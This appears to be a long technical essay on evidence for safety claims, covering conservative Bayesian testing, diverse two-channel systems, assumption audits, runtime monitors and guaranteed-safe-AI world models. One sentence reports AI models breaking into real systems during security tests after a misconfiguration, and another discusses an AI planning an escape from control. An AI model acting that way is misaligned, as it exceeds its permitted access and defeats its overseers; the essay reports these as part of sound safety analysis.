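The theorem is the same in both towns, but the proof is better than the record in one and worse in the other, where its model of the town is more likely to be wrong.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The company can use both the proof and the trial record by treating the proof as a reason for some confidence before the trials, then updating on the results. The usual Bayesian method requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues applied to driverless cars, requires much less. The assessor picks a strict target failure rate ε and states a confidence θ that the system has met it. The method then uses the most pessimistic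 prior that fits this statement.

Suppose the company wants to be confident that the failure rate is at most p, which is higher than ε, after n trials without a failure. The worst prior has two parts:

1. All of θ goes exactly at ε. A system that met its target is then as likely as possible to have failed in the trials, so the clean record supports it as little as possible.
2. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p. These systems aren't good enough, but they get through the trials more often than worse ones would.

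By Bayes' rule, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Set this equal to 0.95. For small rates (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

where 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. If θ is 0.9 and p is much larger than ε, the logarithm is ln(19/9), or about 0.75. The company needs about 0.75/p trials instead of 3/p.

The paper's theorem also allows for failures, and it reduces to the same formula when there are none. With the American death rate as p and a target 100 times stricter, it gives 69 million miles for θ = 0.9 and 476 million miles for θ = 0.1, the figures that replaced RAND's 275 million.

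| Prior confidence θ | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1/p |
| 0.5 | 2.9/p |
| 0.9 | 0.75/p |
| 0.95 | none |

In the last row, somebody who is already 95 percent sure needs no trials, which is a warning that the reduction in trials comes entirely from the prior confidence. The method also can't support any bound stricter than ε, however long the record, because the pessimist assumes that no system is better than ε.

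Zhao and colleagues also calculate how many more miles are needed when a company doubts that conditions match. Suppose a fleet has driven the 69 million miles in one city and moves to another. If the company is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, it needs no further miles. If it is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million more without a death. If it is 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the first city required. Doubt adds miles because the 90 percent confidence in the strict target applied only to the first city, and for the second the company has only the weaker belief that the city is probably no more dangerous.

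### What the log leaves out

Which prior is most pessimistic depends on the question, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They calculated the lowest chance that a system will get through its next m demands without failing. If the question is only whether the failure rate is below p, it makes no difference how bad the bad systems are, so the most pessimistic prior puts them just above p, where trials are least likely to have exposed them. If the question is about future failures, a worse system would fail more often, but the trials would also be more likely to have exposed it, so the most pessimistic prior has to balance the two. An assessor who takes the worst prior for one question and uses it for the other gets an answer that is too optimistic.

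*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) shows that the details in the log matter too. It considers a driverless car's monitor, which either allows a maneuver or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The assessor is 90 percent confident beforehand that the monitor makes at most about one error in ten billion decisions.

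It doesn't matter whether the log distinguishes the two types of error until the monitor first fails, and then it matters a great deal. Suppose the monitor makes 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. How many more correct decisions would restore the assessor's confidence?

- If the log records only "a failure", about 10 billion.
- If the log records which type it was, and the assessor can justify a tiny minimum rate for each type, about 10 trillion.
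- If the log records the type but the assessor can justify a minimum only for the two types combined, no number is enough.

In the last case, the pessimist can assume that a good monitor raises occasional false alarms but never misses a danger. A single missed danger then proves that the monitor isn't good. An assessor with the vaguer log can't draw that conclusion, so the method gives more confidence with less information, even though it is supposed to be conservative.

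The fix is to calculate the confidence for every combination of failure types consistent with the log and use the lowest. This is safe because the confidence from a vague log is a weighted average of the confidences from the detailed logs it could stand for, so it can't be below the lowest of them.

The numbers are illustrative, and probably no engineer believes that good monitors are incapable of one type of error. The infinite requirement mostly shows how little the assessor's stated beliefs rule out. But a company can easily make the underlying mistake of calling an estimate conservative because the formula used to calculate it is conservative. The analysis also assumes the log's labels are correct. The robot company logged each stop during the festival as a success, and none of these theorems would correct those labels.

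### Where would 90 percent confidence come from?

Zhao and colleagues suggest checking what fraction of past systems that went through similar proofs turned out to be free of safety faults. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops this idea using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems.

To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of such systems meet the target, the company needs a history of 29 earlier systems that all met it, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Confirming that each of them met it takes about 3/ε trials without a failure, by the rule of three. If ε is a hundredth of p, each system needs 100 times the testing that the company was trying to shorten.

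The records of verified software aren't nearly that good. Only 51 of the 62 proofs announced for SP1 Hypercube were complete and correct. The verified parts of CompCert have a clean record, but that is one product with unusually expert developers. An assessor could use examples like these to justify a θ of either 0.8 or 0.95, and the table shows how much the choice matters.

Assessors can also ask experts, who may disagree. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The argument was that an AI model lacks the ability to help cyberattackers. They used language models as the experts so that others could reproduce the estimates. The part they examined had only seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 percent confident that all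 seven held, they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, and even if it were reached, P(¬A) would be 5 percent.

### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of code, and assessors required only that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary one is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine a claim about how often one system fails with a claim about how likely the other is to be free of faults.

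As with several versions of one program, nobody can simply multiply the failure rates of two complex channels. Littlewood and Rushby multiply different things. Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

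The plant is in danger only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. A conservative assumption is that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand. Imperfection is a property of the simple channel's whole design, not of a particular demand, so if p_A is known, learning that the simple channel is imperfect doesn't change it. The probability that both conditions hold is therefore p_A times the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

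In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and their estimates may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) likewise distinguish this dependence between beliefs from the dependence between failures, which multiplying the two numbers accounts for.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by adding a probability C that the channels share a fault, and assume that the system then always fails:

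C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

With C at 1 in 100,000, p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the total is 2 in 100,000. Making each channel ten times better would only lower it to about 1 in 100,000, because the shared fault would account for nearly all the risk. They concede that no one has experience assessing the probability of imperfection, though they think the good record of aircraft software supports low values.

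Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo's rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", does not assume that beliefs about p_A and p_B are independent. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent confident of the same for p_B. If both claims are true, the product is below 1 in 100 million. The chance that at least one is false is at most 5 + 10 = 15 percent, so the assessor can be 85 percent confident that the product is below 1 in 100 million.

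A shared fault can disable a system and its backup together, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two of its engines ran out of fuel while other tanks still had plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that seemed healthier was in charge, but it could no longer send commands. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the warning system used its signal only if both computers had failed. The designers' test for a healthy computer was wrong, and that mistake disabled both the pumps and the backup warning.

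The theorem also assumes that either channel can bring about a safe state, such as shutdown for a reactor. A simple, perfectly verified emergency stop would have stopped all forty delivery robots at the festival, but that would not necessarily have made the situation safe. A second channel that can stop the machine also adds unnecessary stops, and Littlewood and Rushby count the losses from these separately.

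### Choosing a proof, a record or both

A proof is better evidence than a tail estimate when the company has few trials and the proof's assumptions are narrow enough to inspect. After 10,000 clean deliveries, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 300 catastrophes per million deliveries. The proof's figure was 20 per million even for the poorly understood town. No feasible record is long enough to verify a target as strict as aviation's, so most of the evidence has to come from an argument about the design, and that argument's error term has to be below the target too.

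A proof is worse evidence than a track record when failures are common enough to count and the surroundings are hard to model. For example, Waymo's driving record gives a better estimate of its crash rate than any theorem about idealized pedestrians could. A proof also loses much of its value if somebody is looking for a gap in its assumptions. The probability of failure when the assumptions are false, P(X|¬A), is then close to 1, because an attacker who finds the gap will use it.

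A proof and a record protect best together when they fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the proof is unsound and a 5 percent chance that the record is misleading. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.05 percent. If both the proof and the record depend on the belief that the streets are quiet in the evening, that chance could be as high as 1 percent, in which case the record adds almost no protection against an unsound proof.

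Engineers can create this kind of overlap when they base different checks on the same model. *IDDMBSE* (2026), a proposed process for designing autonomous machines, combines proofs, statistical tests and runtime monitors, which check a system while it operates. Combining them is sensible because each can catch errors that the others miss, but all three share one model of the system so that a safety argument can draw on a single source. If that model leaves out crowds, the proofs won't cover them, and the tests and monitors may not either.

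Ord and colleagues recommend splitting an assessment between a team that tries to estimate the risk objectively and a team of devil's advocates that tries to demonstrate it. The robot company could similarly have one team model the streets for the proof and another, which hasn't seen the model, decide where and when to run the trials. The second team might also fail to think of a festival, but not because the first team's model left it out.

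## Are assumptions that can be read and checked better evidence than hidden ones?

Anyone who wants to challenge a safety argument needs to know its assumptions. If the delivery robot's proof explicitly assumes that tire grip is at least 0.3, a skeptic can measure the grip on wet leaves. A simulator trained on recordings from one dry July depends on good grip just as much as the proof does, but nobody could discover that by reading its millions of numerical settings.

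The case for writing assumptions down goes like this:

1. People can dispute a written assumption. An engineer from a city with icy winters can object to "at least 0.3" without understanding the rest of the proof.
2. They can test it. A few hours of braking on the worst sidewalks in town might refute it.
3. The robot can monitor it, by comparing how quickly it slows down with the figure in the proof.
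4. The company can revise it. If the worst grip turns out to be 0.2, engineers can put that into the stopping formula and find that the robot must slow from 6 to 5.8 kilometers per hour. With the simulator, they would have to collect new recordings, train it again and hope that it had learned about leaves.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI, a program to prove AI systems safe relative to a model of the world, make the same argument. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that learned models often leave out operating assumptions and safety limits. A network may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without specifying how poor visibility can get before the safety claim stops applying. Zou adds that a system's planner, simulator and monitors may be built on different assumptions about its limits. If one team designed for slopes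 up to 10 degrees and another simulated slopes only up to 8, somebody can spot the mismatch if both figures are written down.

### The assumption that destroyed Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that engineers had carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

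The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers assumed the value would always fit. On Ariane 4 it did, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The value became too large, and the system's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

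The calculation that failed was meant to align the system before launch and had no use in flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, it kept running after lift-off so that crews could quickly resume an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the project kept it so that the rocket would use the same software as its predecessor.

This assumption was only partly hidden. Engineers had looked for every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Several of the project's partners agreed to this. But the source code contained no reference to the reasoning, and the project had so much documentation that the Board concluded the assumption was "essentially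 obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review."

The reviewers also had little to compare it with. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial system's requirements, so nobody tested the system on that trajectory. The system's specification also listed no restrictions on use, and the Board thought such a list would have revealed the mismatch. Engineers ran many simulations of the whole flight, but with a software stand-in for the inertial system. They had planned to include the real one but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered it already qualified. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and the real trajectory reproduced the failure.

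The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, and that outside reviewers judge the substance of arguments instead of checking that somebody had done the verification. I think the case supports writing assumptions down, provided that each one states where it holds and appears in a document that the next team would open. "This value will fit" was true of Ariane 4, but the next team needed to read "this value will fit on Ariane 4's trajectory".

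An explicit assumption can also be false. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

### Lists that are incomplete, unread or wrong

The obvious objection is that a list contains only what somebody thought of, and nobody at the robot company thought of a street festival. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2013) suspects that showing that a list of hazards is complete will be much harder than showing that its entries are correct. Trials on real streets don't depend on such a list, so a method with hidden assumptions can cover more hazards than one with written assumptions.

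A long list of assumptions may also go unread. Rushby doubts that people can reliably review the safety case for any interesting system, because it will be so large. He cites the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan as a sign of this problem.

Listing more assumptions also makes a safety case look weaker. A company that lists 20 independent assumptions and is 99 percent confident in each can be only 82 percent confident that they all hold. A competitor that has the same robot but lists only five can report 95 percent, even though its robot also depends on the other 15.

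A formal proof can make weak premises look respectable. Rushby used a proof assistant to verify the ontological argument for God's existence. Most people who hear this will want to look at the premises, but they may be less suspicious of a proof about brakes. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes another example. If somebody took a file containing a safety proof for a bouncing ball, renamed it "car" and checked it again, the proof would still be valid, but it would not make any car safer.

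Rushby responds by separating two kinds of doubt. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and software can remove most of it. Epistemic doubt is about whether we know enough about the system and the world, including its hazards, and assessing it takes human judgment. Reviewers who let a machine check the logic can spend their time on the premises. Where no formal argument is possible, Rushby would record the step as "because an expert says so", with the reasons attached, so everyone can see where the proof depends on opinion.

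This also helps with long lists, because reviewers can delete an assumption and see whether the proof fails. If they delete the minimum grip from the robot's braking proof, it fails at once. If they delete the 20-kilogram limit on the load, it still works, because the stopping formula doesn't contain the robot's weight. They now know which assumption deserves an afternoon on wet leaves. (The weight limit may still matter for tipping over.)

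Rushby also recommends replacing detailed simulation models with simple limits wherever possible. It is easier to check that a robot always stops within a meter than to check every equation in a model of its brakes. The premises are worth checking because, by his account, every software-related incident in commercial aircraft began with flawed system requirements or with software requirements that didn't match them.

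### How an assumption audit works

An assumption audit usually starts from a safety case, which engineers can draw as a tree. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and evidence supports those. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true too.

Suppose the top claim is that the robot never hits a pedestrian, and the supporting claims are that it doesn't hit anyone at crossings, beside parked vans or outside shops. The top claim follows only if there is nowhere else the robot could hit someone. Bloomfield and Rushby call this further claim a side claim, and it needs its own evidence. If nobody can support it yet, they suggest adding a side claim that means "something missing here", which stays in the diagram as a reminder.

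Auditors then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, which for the claim "the robot stops within a meter" might look like this:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of the robot sliding into a trash can.
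- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a faulty speed sensor in the braking tests.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap between the evidence and the claim. The tests may have been accurate but all on concrete, while the delivery routes include cobblestones.

#### Weighing the evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby worry about confirmation bias, because the people who write a safety case are trying to show that the system is safe. One remedy is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. For evidence e and claim c, they describe a popular measure of weight, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

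[P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)]

Suppose the claim is that robots lose their network connections one at a time, and the evidence is a trial log in which no two robots ever lost them together. If all the trials took place on quiet mornings, the log would probably look like this either way. With a 99 percent chance of such a log if the claim is true and 95 percent if it is false, the weight is 0.04/1.94, or about 0.02. A trial outside a stadium on match day might have chances of 90 and 10 percent, which gives a weight of 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend assigning numbers, and think that "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough. (They also cite a review of 12 proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case, which found that every one could give implausible results.)

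Another remedy is to have a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. This team's role is much like that of the devil's advocates that Ord and colleagues recommend. It has the easier job because one strong objection is enough to defeat the original argument. But if the team works too independently, it may raise objections that are irrelevant to that argument.

Barrett and colleagues say that a case is finished only when the team has refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. New defeaters can appear once the system is in use, so the team also needs a way to add them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for adding them, with spaces for the underlying assumptions, the reviewers' expertise, the circumstances in which the problem arises and any remaining risk.

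None of this shows auditors where to look for defeaters. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar and Hunter (2025) note that the search has no standard structure, and they sort real examples into seven broad categories as a first step toward one.

#### STPA

Hazard analysis has more established search methods. One of them is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts who use STPA look for harm that can occur even when every part works as designed. They follow four steps:

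1. List the losses to prevent, such as deaths or injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. Go through each command and ask when it could be hazardous.
4. Work out what could cause each hazardous case.

The third step comes with standard questions. For the command that stops a robot when it loses its connection, analysts would ask whether it could be dangerous not to stop, to stop at all, to stop too early or too late, or to stay stopped too long. Asking when stopping at all could be dangerous might well lead someone to think of a robot blocking an ambulance. Nobody would have reached that question by looking for broken parts, because nothing on the robots was broken.

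The right answer to an STPA question is easy to see after the festival, but beforehand the analysts would still have to think to list delays to emergency services, such as an ambulance, among the hazards. A control diagram with only one robot in it wouldn't lead them to imagine forty stopping together.

#### A table for the robot

An audit of the robot might produce a table like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | What would refute it | Monitor |
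|---|---|---|---|
| Tire grip is at least 0.3 | Braking tests on wet and dry sidewalks | One stop with less grip | Measure grip whenever the robot brakes |
| No slope is steeper than 10 degrees | Survey of the delivery area | One steeper street | Tilt sensor |
| The robot detects every obstacle 1 meter ahead | Trials with people, carts and vans | One late detection | Compare the camera with the distance sensor |
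| Robots lose their connections one at a time | Trial log from quiet mornings | Two nearby robots going silent together | Count silent robots by street in the control room |
| A stopped robot is safe | Everyone agreed | One stopped robot in somebody's way | None |

The table makes it easy to see that the last row has the weakest evidence and no monitor. The monitor in the third row also can't detect an obstacle that both sensors miss. If the company had made this table before the festival, it might have investigated the last row first, but only if somebody had thought to include it.

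### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks whether an assumption still holds during operation, which an audit before launch can't show. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive such a monitor from a safety proof, using a water tank as an example.

The tank contains x liters and must never contain more than m. A controller reads the level at least once every ε seconds and sets a flow f in liters per second, which is negative when water drains out. The model allows any flow that satisfies

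−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Even if the controller waits the full ε seconds before its next reading, the tank can't overflow. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the level in this model always stays between 0 and m.

The tank's real controller may be a complicated program that nobody has verified, and real water may not behave like the model. The monitor therefore checks whether the model could have produced the change from one set of readings to the next. Checking this directly would be slow because the model includes loops and differential equations, so ModelPlex uses a theorem prover in advance to derive simple arithmetic conditions that guarantee the model allows the change. During operation, the monitor only has to test the readings against these conditions. If they pass, the safety proof applies to that step.

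Suppose the limit is 100 liters, the tank contains 95, and ε is 10 seconds. The flow can then be at most 0.5 liters per second. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks each command before the valves move. If the controller asks for 0.8 liters per second, the monitor rejects the command and substitutes one that is proved safe, such as zero flow.
- The model monitor compares the next reading with the model. After 10 seconds at 0.5 liters per second, the level should be 100. If it is 102, something is wrong with the model or the equipment, and the monitor starts a fallback action. But the tank is already too full.
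- The prediction monitor leaves room for such errors. If the real flow can exceed the commanded flow by up to 0.1 liters per second, it permits commands only up to 0.4.

The prediction monitor can prevent the overflow only if the engineers know how far the real system can depart from the model. If a burst pipe adds 5 liters per second, the allowance of 0.1 won't help. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from its model. The engineers now need only assume that the model's error is at most 0.1, which is much easier to believe than that the model is exact.

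#### A false assumption that does no harm

In Platzer's bouncing ball example, a monitor catches a false assumption. The proof shows that a dropped ball never rises above its starting height, but to keep the mathematics simple, it assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The monitor therefore checks that the ball leaves the ground exactly as fast as it hit. A real ball that lands at 5 meters per second might leave at 4, which would fail the check at the first bounce.

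The monitor has correctly detected that the model is wrong. But a ball that loses speed also stays below its starting height, so the safety claim still holds. A monitor checks whether the proof still applies, which is stricter than checking whether the system is safe. If the fallback has serious drawbacks, engineers will want to weaken the proof's assumptions so that harmless differences don't trigger the fallback.

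#### Why the warning can come too late

The delivery robot can measure its grip only when it brakes. Suppose it drives onto ice at 6 kilometers per hour and detects an obstacle 1 meter ahead. It travels 33 centimeters in the 0.2 seconds it takes to react. It then brakes, and 0.05 seconds later the monitor detects that the robot is slowing down much less than the proof assumes. The fallback action would be to brake hard, but the robot is already doing that, and it needs almost 3 meters to stop with the obstacle less than 60 centimeters away.

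The robot could brake lightly every few meters to test its grip, or slow down whenever the air is near freezing. Both would give an earlier warning.

A monitor is also limited to what the system measures. At the festival, every robot's speed, tilt and distance from pedestrians matched the model. No sensor recorded whether an ambulance was waiting, and the model had no variable for it. The robots' network monitor correctly detected that the connection was gone and started the fallback action, which was to stop. Stopping was safe in the model, but the stopped robots blocked the street, so the monitor helped cause the harm.

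### Do audits find missing assumptions?

There is little measured evidence that audits find missing assumptions. The best of it concerns the narrow task of working out what must be true of a component's inputs for the component to meet a requirement. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021) automated this task in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* because software teams rarely document such assumptions fully.

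The tool runs many tests on a simulated component and records which ones pass. It then evolves formulas that separate passing inputs from failing ones, keeping and modifying the most successful. A model checker tries to prove that the component meets the requirement whenever the formula holds. If the proof succeeds, the formula is called sound. It should also be as permissive as possible, since a formula that ruled out nearly every input would be sound but useless.

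Gaaloul and colleagues tested the tool on 32 combinations of a requirement and a type of input signal, drawn from four Lockheed Martin benchmark models and one real satellite component. It found a sound assumption for 31 of them, while an earlier method based on decision trees found one for 26 and random search found one for 22.

The satellite component controls which way the satellite points. One requirement is that it command almost no torque about one axis when the satellite is already pointing the right way. Analyzed alone, the component seemed to violate this. It met the requirement only under a condition on the satellite's rotation and the momentum of its reaction wheels, and the engineers needed a ten-term formula to express that condition. When the researchers set the tool to favor permissive assumptions, it came close to the engineers' formula, but the model checker couldn't confirm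 the result. When they set it to favor provable assumptions, the tool found a simpler assumption in about six hours.

That is useful, but "sound" doesn't mean that the assumption is true in orbit, which somebody still has to check separately. The tool also works only with the inputs and requirements it receives. For Ariane 5, a tool like this might have reported that horizontal velocity must stay below some limit, and an engineer could have compared that limit with the new trajectory. It would have found nothing for the festival, because ambulances weren't an input.

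AI reviewers might search more widely. Dubray's audit of restaurant payment software, which found seven gaps, offers some encouragement. After the AI agents had listed the failures that their model allowed, they went through each communication channel and looked for failures missing from the list. They added crashes followed by a restart, outdated readings and second attempts at payment, and each addition exposed more moments at which something could go wrong. Rechecking the repaired software also exposed a defect in the repair. This method requires a written list. But this was one project without a comparison group, and Claude models had written the payment software as well as auditing it.

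Other research on AI reviewers mostly examines whether using them is feasible. *CoDefeater* (2024) examined how well language models identify defeaters in two case studies. Two cases are too few to show how often a model would miss an important assumption in a new system. A better test would delete known assumptions from many finished safety cases and count how many the reviewers recover, with and without a structured audit. That test would still be limited to assumptions that somebody has already identified.

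A company can roughly estimate how many assumptions its own audit missed by using two teams. Suppose one team finds 20 assumptions, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's assumptions, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 are about half of the total, which would be about 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about 5 are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in the next catch.

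The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every assumption is equally easy to find. Two teams of robot engineers will tend to notice and overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low. If neither team would ever think of a festival, that possibility doesn't affect the calculation.

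## Can a world model be made conservative enough to cover what nobody foresaw?

In an assumption audit, the teams can't list a festival that none of them would think of, but a loose enough model might allow for one anyway. For example, a model in which any number of robots may lose their connections at any moment, for any reason, includes the evening when forty stopped at once. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to model the surroundings of powerful AI systems in this conservative way and then prove the systems safe.

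### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose putting three components between an AI and the world:

- The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and produces what might happen next and what the AI might observe.
- The safety specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to the AI's policy in that world model, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt.
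- The verifier takes the policy and the world model and calculates or estimates this number, ideally with a proof that others can check.

The AI may act only if the result falls in an acceptable range. The AI can be a black box because the verifier checks only its outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
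| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to randomized templates |
| 4–5 | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

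They think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. But even a level 10 guarantee holds only relative to the world model, which is rated on a separate scale. On that scale, a level 1 model is a trained black-box simulator, a level 3 model has been fully audited by experts, and a level 4 model has been proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. A level 9 proof about a level 1 model would show only that a robot is safe in the simulator, and some learned simulators show a robot completing its task after it failed to grasp the object.

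The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, including effects that nobody has thought of.

### The objection that the problem has only moved

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so any guarantee about the physical world covers only a rough approximation of it. Engineers formally verified onboard software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out certain design errors, but it didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of the risk.

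Dickson also says supporters expect to guarantee failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal doesn't depend on this, since the specification can allow some probability of harm.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model still has to convince everyone that the model matches the world, so "you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software-testing library and likes formal verification, but would rather spend the time on threat modeling. That means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't, which also depends on somebody thinking of the threat.

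### The reply that a model need not be exact

Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that no model matches the world perfectly but argues that a useful model only has to be sound, not complete. A model is sound if everything it implies about the world is true, and complete if every truth about the world follows from it. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" is true of a room at 20 degrees and of a room at 49. A sound overapproximation consists of statements like this, which are true but not exact.

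Ammann, Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it doesn't show that a world model's assumptions are more likely to hold than those behind a trial on real streets.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an AI planning an escape needs to understand only one route, while a proof that it can't escape has to cover every route. The AI's understanding might also take a form that no person can audit.

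### A warehouse with an unpredicted temperature

A model can leave a quantity open in two ways. A nondeterministic model gives a set of possible outcomes without probabilities, as the braking proof did with its range of tire grips. A model with imprecise probabilities gives a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single one. A credal set is useful under Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has good grounds for any particular probability.

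Suppose an AI controls the charging of the robot company's spare batteries in a warehouse. The specification is that no battery may get hotter than 60 °C. The world model consists of two statements:

1. The room stays below 50 °C.
2. A charging battery is at most 8 °C hotter than the room.

Every battery therefore stays below 58 °C, however the AI schedules the charging. The model doesn't forecast the room's temperature or include the weather, the insulation or how often people leave the door open, and the proof is equally valid in winter and summer.

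Now suppose the room depends on a fan. The engineers are confident that it fails on at most one day in 100,000, but they don't know the exact rate. All they know about the room without a fan is that it can't get hotter than 55 °C. The credal set C contains every probability distribution that fits these facts, and the verifier calculates

max over P in C of P(a battery gets hotter than 60 °C)

A battery can pass 60 °C only if the room passes 52 °C. In the worst distribution in C, the fan fails once in 100,000 days, and the room passes 52 °C every time the fan fails. The risk is therefore at most one in 100,000 per day, or about 0.4 percent per year.

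An ordinary probabilistic model would also need a distribution for the room's temperature after the fan fails. If an engineer guessed that the room would pass 52 °C in 1 percent of failures, the calculated risk would be 100 times lower, but that reduction would come entirely from the guess.

### Which surprises fit inside the model

Suppose a bakery moves in next door and puts its oven against the shared wall. Nobody foresaw this, and the model has no variable for ovens. If the oven warms the room from 25 to 38 °C, the proof still holds, because the model already allowed for 38 °C. The engineers covered a cause they never listed by bounding its effect, and to that extent a conservative model escapes unknown unknowns.

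If the oven and a heat wave together bring the room to 53 °C, a battery can reach 61 °C and the guarantee fails. If the 50 °C limit came from a few summers of temperature readings, it is an extrapolation from a short record and has the usual problems of such extrapolations.

A dented battery can short-circuit and catch fire in a room at 20 °C, which makes the second statement false. The engineers could drop that statement so that the model allows batteries to reach any temperature at any time, but then they could not prove any charging schedule safe. Raising the temperature limit for the room also reduces the charging they can prove safe, but more gradually. If the extra heat is proportional to charging power, a limit of 55 °C restricts charging to about 60 percent of full power, and a limit of 60 °C rules out charging altogether.

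A model that allows everything can't be used to prove anything about what happens in the warehouse. It can still support proofs about the AI's own commands, for example that the AI never requests more than full power. Such proofs sit at the top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed.

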